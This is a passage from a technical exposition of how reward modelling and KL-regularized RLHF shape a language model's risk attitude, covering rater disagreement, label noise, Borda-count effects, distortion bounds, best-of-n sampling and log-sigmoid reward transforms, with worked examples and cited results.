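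Real tasks often mix chance and choice. Suppose the policy can still submit the small fix if the redesign fails its test, and the reference policy does so half the time. At β = 1, the state after a failed test is worth log((0.43 + 5.67)/2), or 1.11, and the policy then chooses the small fix 93% of the time. Before the test, the redesign is worth the average of 4.60 and 1.11, which is 2.85 instead of 1.87. The policy now favors the redesign over the small fix by 3.1 to 1, whereas conditioning on success would have given 9 to 1. Being able to react to a failure adds value, but the library's uncertainty still adds none.

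### Separate penalties for the policy and the environment

Control theorists have long used the logarithm of an average exponential to make a controller sensitive to risk. Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, credit the approach to Jacobson and describe how a single parameter sets the controller's attitude to risk. The controller seeks risk when the parameter is positive, avoids it when the parameter is negative, and is neutral when the parameter is near zero.

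Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, combine this parameter with the penalty on the policy. In their formulation, the optimization chooses both a policy and an imaginary set of chances for the environment. One KL penalty ties the policy to a reference policy, a separate one ties the imaginary chances to the true ones, and each has its own coefficient. They write the problem in terms of costs and use the inverses of the coefficients; in the convention used here, the value of an action whose result depends on chance is

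Q(a) = β_env · log E[ exp(r/β_env) | a ]

A positive β_env shifts the imaginary chances away from the true ones towards good outcomes, as if the agent were lucky, while a negative one shifts them towards bad outcomes, as if an opponent could interfere but was penalized for doing so. As β_env goes to plus or minus infinity, Q(a) approaches the plain average, which uses the true chances. The table applies this to the redesign that depends on the library, with the policy's own coefficient at 1.

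| β_env | Redesign's value in score | Certainty equivalent | Odds of redesign against safe fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.91 | 98.0% | 8.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 93.0% | 2.3 to 1 |
| No limit (true chances) | 1.87 | 86.7% | 1.15 to 1 |
| −5 | 1.17 | 76.3% | 1 to 1.8 |
| −1 | −0.16 | 46.0% | 1 to 6.6 |

Conditioning on success is the special case in which the two coefficients are equal and positive. Bhole and colleagues show that this case is mathematically convenient, for instance because the recursion becomes linear and can be solved by sampling from the reference behaviour alone. But it also implies a risk attitude that the designer may not have wanted. When the environment is deterministic, β_env has no effect, because any event with zero true probability also has zero imaginary probability. The distinction between gambles the policy controls and gambles it does not therefore matters when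 a model uses tools, but not when it only writes text.

The paper also traces the two solutions to the direction of a KL divergence. Let p* be the reference distribution over complete transcripts, including the tool's results, multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalized. Let p_π be the distribution over transcripts that a policy produces in the real environment. Minimizing KL(p_π ‖ p*) gives the solution that uses the true chances, while minimizing KL(p* ‖ p_π) gives the one that conditions on success.

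Minimizing KL(p* ‖ p_π) amounts to imitating transcripts drawn from p*. A developer who collects complete transcripts, weights them by exp(r/β) and fine-tunes the model on them would therefore train the optimistic policy. Keeping only the best transcripts causes a similar problem. If the developer keeps only those that score above 4, every remaining transcript shows a redesign that worked, and the model learns always to redesign, no matter how badly the other half of the redesigns turned out. Running the tool several times for the same action and averaging the scores before weighting would reduce the bias.

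### β as a dial

The KL coefficient affects the two kinds of gamble differently. In the table, the reference policy again chooses the redesign and the safe fix equally often, and each version of the redesign has a reference or true chance of one half.

| β | Certainty equivalent if controlled | Redesign's lead if controlled | Redesign's lead if uncontrolled | Excellent version after controlled opening |
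|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 93.0% | 1.18 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 8.8 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 153 to 1 | 1.32 to 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 1.3 trillion to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | over 99.9% |

When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference policy, and the value of an opening is nearly its average score. The policy is then almost neutral towards spread in scores, but differences between openings also barely affect its choices. When β is small, the value of an opening is nearly the score of its best continuation, and the policy almost always gives the top-scoring response.

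For an uncontrolled gamble, the certainty equivalent is 86.7% at every β. Lowering β makes the policy follow the average scores more strictly but does not change which option has the higher average. For a controlled gamble, β can change the ranking. If the excellent redesign had a win probability of 98%, the opening's average score would be 1.52, below the safe fix's 1.73, but the tilted policy would still favour the redesign at any β below about 13.

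Developers can set a KL budget instead of a penalty. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that the policy with the highest average score within the budget is again a tilted policy, with an exponent just large enough to use up the budget. They apply the budget to each prompt separately, so the implied β and the premium for spread differ between prompts. Doubling all the scores does not change the policy under a budget, because the exponent halves.

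Repeated training can also lower the effective β. Suppose a developer trains a policy, makes it the new reference and trains again. If the scores stay the same and each round reaches its optimum, n rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/n. Bhole and colleagues prove that each such round improves the original objective, without the policy penalty, or leaves it unchanged. Resetting the reference several times therefore favours openings with a few excellent continuations more strongly than a single round at the same β does.

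### Matching choice shares

If the reference policy gives every response equally often, the tilted policy at β = 1 follows Luce's choice rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to larger sets. Each response's probability is its share of the total strength, exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses. The shares are 94.2% for the excellent redesign, 5.4% for the safe fix and 0.4% for the botched redesign. If raters followed Luce's rule, they would choose among the three responses in the same proportions.

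Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a policy should match raters' preference shares when a question has no single correct answer. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%. The penalty prevents this, but it also pulls the policy toward the reference policy's probabilities. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a coffee recommendation to a tea recommendation, and the reference policy recommends tea nine times as often as coffee. At β = 1, the tilted policy recommends coffee only 14% of the time, even though the reward model describes the raters' preferences exactly.

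If the reference policy gives one of two responses almost all the probability, the trained policy will too, unless the score difference is large enough to overcome this. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model's relative probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They prove that replacing the KL divergence with others of the same general type doesn't remove the bias.

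The argument applies to risky openings. The odds of 8.8 to 1 assumed that the reference policy used both openings equally often. If only one in a hundred of its answers opened by announcing a redesign, the tilted policy at β = 1 would choose that opening about 8% of the time.

The evidence for collapse in practice is less clear, because it compares the probabilities of individual strings. A string's probability falls roughly exponentially with its length, as Xiao and colleagues note, so a short answer can be vastly more probable than a long one that makes the same recommendation. A model can also recommend coffee in thousands of ways. To find out whether it underrepresents tea drinkers' preference, we would have to add up the probabilities of all answers that recommend tea, and a large gap between two strings' probabilities doesn't tell us that total.

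To remove the reference policy's influence, Xiao and colleagues look for a regularizer R(π), added to the score, that makes the optimal policy equal to the Luce shares. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each response gives

r + R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant

Under the Luce shares, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this and integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The objective is therefore the average score plus exactly 1 times the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are.

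This regularizer produced gibberish when used directly. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. (Perplexity measures how improbable text is under a model, per token, and is usually low for natural text.) This probably happened because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones and their reward scores are unreliable. The final method therefore applies the new regularizer only to responses that are sufficiently probable under the reference model, and it keeps the KL penalty for the others. The method of Xiao and colleagues reduced the divergence between the trained models' pairwise preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The improvement is substantial on this measure, which they designed for the purpose, but neither model came close to a perfect match.

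Matching also changes what an opening is worth. Without a reference policy to average over, the weight of an opening is the sum of exp(r) over its continuations, so its value is

V(a) = log(number of continuations) + log(average of exp(r) over them)

An opening is now favored for having many possible continuations as well as for the spread in their scores. In the programming example, the risky opening leads to two versions and the safe one to a single answer, so the redesign's lead doubles from 8.8:1 to 17.5:1. If the small fix could also be worded in two equally good ways, the lead would return to 8.8:1, even though the quality of both options would be the same as before.

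## Rater disagreement and label noise inside a score

When raters disagree about the redesign, half of them prefer it to the comparison response 99% of the time and the other half only 30% of the time. The reward model can't score these two outcomes separately, as it could when the outcome depended on later choices or a software library. Fitting the reward model therefore determines how much the disagreement counts before anyone trains a policy.

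### Averaging before the link

A reward model normally receives a prompt and a response, but not the rater's identity. In the pooled data the redesign wins 64.5% of its comparisons, so its score is log(0.645/0.355), or 0.60. Averaging the two groups' own scores, 4.60 and −0.85, would have given 1.87. If r_i is rater i's own score for a response, the fit computes

logit( E_i[ σ(r_i) ] ), not E_i[ r_i ]

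The raters all agree about the safe fix, so its score stays at 1.73. At β = 1, the policy therefore favours the safe fix by 3.1 to 1. When chance determined which of the same two win probabilities applied, the policy favoured the redesign by 1.15 to 1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same property. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) repeats its derivation for a population with several types of user. The policy that maximizes the average score across users depends on E_i[r_i], but the comparisons depend on E_i[σ(r_i)]. DPO finds that policy only if averaging before the logistic function gives nearly the same result as averaging after it, which requires users to have similar scores or weak preferences.

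The policy is thus risk-neutral in win probability when raters disagree, but risk-neutral in log-odds when the outcome depends on chance. It would choose the redesign if a library had a 47% chance of working, but it would choose a redesign that divides raters only if enthusiasts made up at least 80% of them. If the aim is for a randomly chosen rater to prefer the policy's response to the fixed one, the policy handles disagreement correctly but is too willing to gamble on chance.

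Pooling also loses information. A win rate of 64.5% could come from two opposed groups of raters with an average score of 1.87, or from raters who all have a score of 0.60. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. In their proof, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, while all value A at 0. If the values of B were 1 and −3 instead, B's average would fall from 1 to −1, but the raters would still split evenly between A and B. The proof assumes that raters always choose the option they value more. Halpern and colleagues report that the problem remains when choices are random, unless the link function is a straight line.

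### How far disagreement shrinks a score

There is a simple rule if raters' own scores for a response follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. It is easiest to derive under the probit link, where a rater with score t prefers the response with probability Φ(t), the chance that a standard normal noise term falls below t. Drawing a rater at random adds an independent normal variable with variance s², so the total variance is 1 + s² and the average win probability is

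Φ( m / √(1 + s²) )

Inverting the link gives a fitted score of exactly m/√(1 + s²). The logistic function has no exact counterpart, but σ(t) is close to Φ(t·√(π/8)), which has the same slope at zero. The same argument then gives

fitted score ≈ m / √(1 + πs²/8)

A standard deviation of 1 divides the score by 1.18, and a standard deviation of 3 divides it by 2.13. For m = 2 and s = 2, the rule gives 1.25 and the exact value is 1.24. The rule is less accurate when raters split into two sharply opposed camps. The redesign's scores have a mean of 1.87 and a standard deviation of 2.72, for which the rule gives 0.95 and the exact value is 0.60.

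Disagreement among raters pulls a response's score towards that of the comparison response, which lowers the score if the response is good on average and raises it if the response is poor. A response with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 3 gets about 1.17 and loses to the safe fix. A response with a mean of −2.5 and the same spread gets about −1.17, so it beats one that every rater puts at −1.73. This happens because the logistic function is concave above zero and convex below, the mirror image of the logit.

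If all responses divided raters equally, every score would shrink by the same factor, which would have the same effect as a larger β. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, given a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Problems arise when some responses divide raters more than others.

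### One score for several pairs

The choice of comparison response affects score differences when raters disagree, but not when they all follow a single Bradley–Terry model. When the redesign and the safe fix are compared directly, the enthusiasts prefer the redesign 94.6% of the time and the sceptics 7.0%, for an average of 50.8%. Raters as a whole are almost evenly split between the two, even though the safe fix does much better against the comparison response. No three scores can reproduce these win rates. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters is not itself a Bradley–Terry model.

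*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what the fit recovers instead. The fit minimizes the average KL divergence from each pair's actual win rate to its predicted one, treating both rates as biased coins and weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If the three pairs in the example are equally common, the best fit is as follows.

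| Pair | Actual win rate of the first | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign against comparison response | 64.5% | 72.2% |
| Safe fix against comparison response | 85.0% | 77.3% |
| Redesign against safe fix | 50.8% | 43.2% |

The safe fix now leads by only 0.28, so at β = 1 the policy favours it by 1.3 to 1 instead of 3.1 to 1. The redesign would rank first if it were compared directly with the safe fix more than about 13 times as often as each of the other pairs was compared. The raters are the same in all these datasets, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't remove the difference.

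Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the individual labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. This would put the redesign first, because it beats the comparison response and, barely, the safe fix. It also removes all information about the distances between responses, because the winner of each pair now appears to win every time. Without regularization, the scores would grow without limit.

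A Bradley–Terry model can also fit well when its scores don't measure raters' opinions. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model can represent the data whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The score is then log(p₊/p₋). A developer could produce such data without any raters by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. The distances between scores, and therefore the gambles the policy accepts, would then depend on how differently the two models write.

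### Borda count

The fitted distances depend on the mix of pairs, but the fit often ranks responses by their average win probability. It does so when all pairs are equally common, as in the earlier case with four responses, because it matches each response's predicted wins to its observed wins. The same ranking holds whenever both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. This average is called the Borda count, after an 18th-century voting rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the match between predicted and observed wins back to Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the ranking result for hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater applied.

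*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each rival three votes to two, but red wins seven pairwise votes in total to blue's six, because everyone prefers red to green. Reward training therefore favours red, though it would favour blue if green were not in the data. Fitting reward scores to the three pairs puts red about 0.3 above blue, so at β = 1 a policy with a uniform reference would choose red 1.36 times as often as blue. At a much smaller β, it would choose red almost every time.

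Borda count has its own risk attitude towards disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters always choose the response they value more, a response's Borda count is its percentile in each rater's own ranking of all responses, averaged over raters. The fit is therefore risk-neutral in percentiles, and a strong preference counts no more than a weak one that gives the same rank. In one of their examples, 60% of raters value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for B, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. B still ranks first because 90% of raters prefer it to C, while only 60% prefer A to C.

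Shirali and colleagues call a similar effect mediocrity promotion. In their example, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average score of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, yet medium summaries rank first. They win only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, which gives a fitted lead of 0.013. β would have to be below 0.02 for that lead to make them even twice as likely. At moderate β, the larger problem is that the policy hardly distinguishes between the options.

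The same paper looks for the effect in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. It groups respondents by political leaning and estimates each group's scores from its answers. Borda count ranks the second-least likely option first, although no group prefers it most. The average score ranks "not at all likely" first. A modest change in how often each option appears in comparisons also changes the Borda winner. The question was picked from a larger set of surveys, so the example shows that such reversals can occur with real opinions but not how common they are.

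### Random labels and the unit of the score

Raters also make mistakes, and some mistakes change only the scale of the scores. Suppose raters become less decisive, so that all odds fall to their square roots and 9:1 becomes 3:1. Every score then halves, which has the same effect as doubling β. The redesign would still be worth slightly more than the safe fix if chance decided its outcome. But if the policy controlled the outcome, the redesign's lead at β = 1 would fall from 8.8:1 to 2.2:1. The unit of a Bradley–Terry score thus depends on how consistently raters choose, and a given β implies weaker optimization when they choose less consistently.

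Careless errors have a different effect because they also occur on easy pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, on the grounds that the error rate doesn't fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. If 10% of labels are coin flips, a true win probability p appears in the data as

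0.05 + 0.9p

The recorded win rate can't exceed 95%, so a plain Bradley–Terry fit never gives a score above log 19, or 2.94, however good the response is. The noise hardly affects middling scores but limits high ones, where the steepening logit would otherwise make the policy risk-seeking. A small gain in win probability raises the score about 25 times as much at 99% as at 50% without noise, but only 4.5 times as much with it.

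This is enough to reverse the choice in the example. The excellent redesign's score falls from 4.60 to 2.77 and the failed one's rises from −0.85 to −0.75, so their average is 1.01, below the safe fix's 1.48. If chance decides the outcome, the policy now prefers the safe fix at every value of β. The next table gives the redesign's odds against the safe fix at β = 1 for each source of uncertainty.

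| What decides between 99% and 30% | No random labels | 10% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own continuation | 8.8 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Chance | 1.15 to 1 | 1 to 1.6 |
| Which rater judges | 1 to 3.1 | 1 to 2.6 |

Making about 0.8% of labels random would be enough to reverse the choice under chance. But noise doesn't make the policy risk-averse in win probability. With 10% random labels, the redesign's certainty equivalent falls from 86.7% to about 76%, which is still above its average of 64.5%.

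Christiano and colleagues included the 10% of random answers in the likelihood when predicting win rates. If the assumed rate is right, this undoes the compression: a recorded win rate of 94.1% again implies a true one of 99% and a score of 4.60. If raters answer randomly less often, the correction overshoots. With only 5% random labels, the excellent redesign would win 96.6% of its recorded comparisons, which is more than the model can predict at any finite score. Correcting for noise restores the policy's appetite for risk and can exaggerate it. However, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed standard deviation before training their agents, so those rewards were no longer in log-odds units.

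The 10% figure has little support. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues don't explain how they chose it, and instead estimates the share of random answers from the data.

Agreement rates are a poor substitute for such an estimate. When Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel comparisons of chatbot answers by the original criterion, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, a rate they describe as similar to that between researchers and hired raters on the same data. Two independent judges who each pick the favoured response with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 63% agreement corresponds to a p of about 76%. If 10% of each judge's labels were random and the rest always correct, the two judges would agree about 90% of the time. But low agreement can also come from close calls or differences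 in taste, and the cap on scores depends on the error rate for lopsided pairs. One could measure that rate by asking many raters to repeat comparisons with an obvious answer.

### The loss in average utility

When raters disagree, how decisive they are can affect the ranking of responses as well as the scale of the scores. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one response has an average score of 4.5 and another has 5. With ordinary Bradley–Terry raters, the fitted model ranks the lower-scoring response first. If every rater becomes half as decisive, the order reverses and matches the averages. Hesitant choices carry more information about the strength of a preference. The logistic function is nearly straight for small differences, so averaging hesitant raters' win probabilities is nearly the same as averaging their scores.

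Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this into a bound on how much average utility a method can lose. Each rater's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and the rater prefers x to y with probability σ(b·(u(x) − u(y))). (They write β for b, which measures decisiveness and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. If each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

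(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

even with unlimited raters. The bound is 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.5 at b = 5.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. At b = 5, suppose 2.5% of raters value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits the votes evenly, so the data don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though its average utility is about 0.025, compared with 0.01 for any other. Each minority rater's preference is a hundred times as strong as a majority rater's, but because the logistic function flattens out, it shifts the win rate only about 40 times as much.

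Without a KL penalty, the distortion from reward training grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in b. With a limit on KL divergence, it can grow exponentially. The example that shows this has three responses, A, B and C. Nearly all raters like C best and slightly prefer A to B, but a tiny minority loves B. Almost all comparisons involve C, which nearly always wins, so the ranking of A and B depends on their rare wins over C. At b = 10, three raters in 10,000 who love B are enough to put it ahead of A, although A's average utility is more than 300 times as high. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit prevents the trained policy from producing it often, so the policy favors B, the higher-scoring of the other two.

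This requires comparison pairs that look very different from the reference policy's answers. Developers who sample pairs from the model they are about to train avoid the mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get in that case. They also show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound under any KL limit. This method does not use scores and instead searches for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy within the limit. These results describe the worst-case population, and an ordinary one may lose much less.

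### Keeping the spread

A reward model could also report how much raters disagree, which would let developers choose the attitude to disagreement themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues train two models of this kind. One gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that A beats B with probability

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

This is the probit shrinkage rule with a separate spread for each response, so the spread can represent rater disagreement instead of the mean. The other model distributes each response's probability over ten evenly spaced values.

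They tested these models on a dataset in which raters judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. At first, the criterion could be inferred from the prompt, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B as a reward model and had it score 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. For the risk-averse versions, they replaced the mean with the 1% quantile, the value that an answer's score falls below only 1% of the time.

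| Reward model, trained on both criteria | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, using the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful but helpful answers are the ones on which the two criteria disagree, so a penalty for spread lowers their scores. The standard model also preferred them less often than the new models' means did, as expected if ordinary fitting already shrinks the scores of divisive responses that are good on average. But the sample is small. The best risk-averse model made 22 fewer errors than the standard one, while the model with a mean and spread made only nine fewer, which could be chance. The researchers also built the disagreement into the data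 and only scored existing answers, without training a policy.

Scoring a response by the 1% quantile of raters' scores is extremely risk-averse. Suppose 97% of raters preferred the redesign to the comparison response 99% of the time, and the remaining 3% preferred it 30% of the time. Its overall win rate would be about 97%, and an ordinary fit against the comparison response would rank it well above the safe fix. Its 1% quantile score would be −0.85, which would rank it below the safe fix.

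## Transforming the score before optimization: log-sigmoid and exponentiation

A reward model that outputs a spread gives developers control over one kind of uncertainty, disagreement among raters. A simpler intervention, which affects every kind, is to leave the reward model unchanged and pass its score through an increasing function g before training the policy. This preserves the ranking of responses but changes the gaps between their scores, which changes the gambles the policy accepts.

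### A KL coefficient that varies with the score

With g(r) in place of r, the tilted policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( g(r(y))/β )

Take two responses whose scores differ by a small amount δ. Training on the raw scores changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of exp(δ/β). Training on g(r) changes it by about exp(g′(r)·δ/β), because g stretches the gap by its slope. Near the score r, the policy therefore behaves as if the KL coefficient were

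β / g′(r)

When the gap between two scores is large, the average slope of g between them replaces g′(r). The table gives the local coefficient for the raw score and three transformations.

| What the objective averages | At 30% (failed redesign) | At 50% | At 85% (safe fix) | At 99% (excellent redesign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, r | β | β | β | β |
| Log of win probability | 1.4β | 2β | 6.7β | 100β |
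| Win probability | 4.8β | 4β | 7.8β | 101β |
| Odds | 2.3β | β | 0.18β | 0.01β |

A linear g has the same slope everywhere, so the developer could get the same effect by changing β. With a curved g, equal differences in score affect the policy more in some parts of the scale than in others, which changing β alone cannot achieve.

The curvature also sets the risk attitude. When chance decides the outcome, the objective averages g(r), so Pratt's coefficient of risk aversion in score is −g″/g′, whatever β is. When the policy controls the outcome, it values an opening as if its utility were exp(g(r)/β), and differentiating twice gives the coefficient

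−g″(r)/g′(r) − g′(r)/β

The second term is the premium for control, calculated with the local KL coefficient. As scores rise, a concave g therefore counteracts risk-taking both by bending the utility function down and by shrinking the premium through its falling slope.

### Best-of-n selection

Some developers skip training and use best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the model and returns the one with the highest score. Applying an increasing g to the scores doesn't change which response is returned, because it preserves their order. Suppose the reference policy writes the safe fix half the time and each version of the redesign a quarter of the time. Best-of-4 then returns the excellent redesign 68% of the time, the safe fix 31% and the failed redesign 0.4%, whether the scores are log-odds, odds or anything else that ranks the responses the same way. These proportions would be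 the same if the excellent redesign had a win probability of 86% instead of 99%, whereas the tilted policy at β = 1 would write it 34% of the time instead of 89%.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, give a formula that shows why. Let C(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below y, in other words y's percentile. If no two responses tie, best-of-n sampling from the reference policy returns y with probability

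n · π_ref(y) · C(y)^(n−1)

The best-of-n formula depends on the score only through its percentile C, which an increasing g doesn't change. The formula also has the form of a tilted policy, because the weight C^(n−1) equals exp(log C/β) with β = 1/(n−1). Best-of-4 is therefore what KL-regularized training would produce at β = 1/3 if the score were the logarithm of the percentile. So best-of-n selection has a fixed risk attitude that doesn't depend on the distances between scores.

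The invariance holds only when there is a single reward and each finished response gets one score. If a developer transforms two rewards before adding them, or ranks actions by their average score over several tool results, g can change which response or action ranks first.

### Where to put the centre

The Bradley–Terry fit leaves a constant free for each prompt, and adding it to the scores doesn't affect the optimized policy if the transformation g is a straight line. When g is curved, its slope changes with the score, so the same shift moves the responses to a flatter or steeper part of the curve and can change the policy.

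The logarithm of σ(r), for example, is nearly flat for large r. With the comparison response scored at zero, training on log σ(r) at β = 1 favours the safe fix over an uncontrolled redesign by 1.56 to 1. If the fit had happened to add 5 to every score for this prompt, all the responses would lie on the flat part and the ratio would be 1.01 to 1. If it had subtracted 5, they would lie where the function is nearly linear and the ratio would be 1.08 to 1.

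Subtracting the score of a reference point for the same prompt before applying g cancels the constant. The reference point can be a fixed text, a sample from the reference policy or a percentile of many such samples, and the choice determines where the curve bends. Exponential functions only partly need this correction. Adding a constant c to r multiplies exp(κr) by exp(κc), which leaves every choice between uncontrolled gambles unchanged but effectively divides β by exp(κc).

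### Log-sigmoid scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a particular g from a statement of what training is for. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the policy to produce what the reference policy would produce, given that the result is good. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies each response's probability by its chance of being good. An exponent sets how strongly:

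π_target(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β)

KL-regularized training on a score u gives π_ref(y)·exp(u/β), so the two policies coincide if u = log P(good | y). Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of beating a response with score r_ref is σ(r − r_ref). The transformed score is therefore

u = log σ( r − r_ref )

If the reference response is also the comparison response, u is log p, the logarithm of the win probability. Its slope with respect to the score is 1 − p. When the score is far below that of the reference response, the slope is close to 1, so optimizing u is much like optimizing the raw score. The slope is one half when the two scores are equal and falls towards zero as the score rises above the reference.

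Wang and colleagues illustrate the flattening with two responses that beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, optimizing the raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by 10, compared with the reference policy, while optimizing the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

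Pratt's coefficient for u, measured in score, is p, so a policy trained on u is nearly neutral towards gambles on the score when all the outcomes are poor and becomes more averse as they improve. Measured in win probability, the coefficient is 1/p, which is always positive, so the policy is risk-averse even above 50%, where a policy trained on the logit is risk-seeking.

This reverses the choice in the programming example. If chance decides how the redesign turns out, the objective averages log 0.99 and log 0.30, so the certainty equivalent is the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, 54.5%, compared with 86.7% when averaging log-odds. At β = 1, the policy favours the safe fix by 0.85/0.545, or 1.56 to 1. The redesign would break even if the excellent outcome had a probability of about 87%.

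If the policy controls the outcome, the redesign's weight at β = 1 is the average of exp(u), its win probability. That average is 64.5%, so the policy favours the safe fix by only 1.32 to 1. After opening with a redesign, it writes the excellent version 77% of the time, compared with 99.6% under raw scores. Under stronger optimization, the controlled redesign still overtakes the safe fix once β falls below about 0.22. At β = 0.1 it leads by 2.3 to 1, compared with more than a trillion to one under raw scores.

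When a response's outcome is random, training on u is also more cautious than the intended goal of conditioning on a good result. A redesign that relies on an unreliable library beats the reference response 64.5% of the time, so conditioning on a good result would weight it by 0.645. A developer who runs the tool, scores the result and maximizes the average of u weights it by 0.545 instead, because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. To match the goal, the developer would have to average the win probabilities over several runs and then take the logarithm.

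Moving the reference point changes how risk-averse the policy is. With the stronger comparison response from the earlier example, which beats the original 90% of the time, the preference for the safe fix over an uncontrolled redesign rises to 1.89 to 1. With the weaker one, it falls to 1.10 to 1 because all three outcomes are then close to the flat part of the curve. The redesign becomes the better option only if the reference response beats the original more than 99.6% of the time. A reference that strong is better than even the excellent redesign, so the outcomes lie almost entirely on the straight part of the curve.

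### The 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on models that are small by current standards. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, about 44,000 and 42,000 pairs, and split each set in half between reward modelling and policy training. The reward models were T5-base, with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS. They fine-tuned it on the preferred helpful answers, then trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO) at several values of β.

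For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations on "I can't answer that", which are harmless enough to serve as a standard. A canned reply can't serve as a standard of helpfulness, so the reference score for helpfulness was the 85th percentile, estimated for each prompt from the scores of 64 answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. This was meant to make the reference good but achievable, and to keep it in the range where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful.

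The evaluation used two judges. The first was a larger reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same comparisons. A response won if it scored above the 85th percentile of the fine-tuned model's answers for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The second was a prompted PaLM-2 model that compared the trained policy's answers with the fine-tuned model's. Under both judges, the policies trained on transformed scores won more often than those trained on raw scores at every level of KL divergence.

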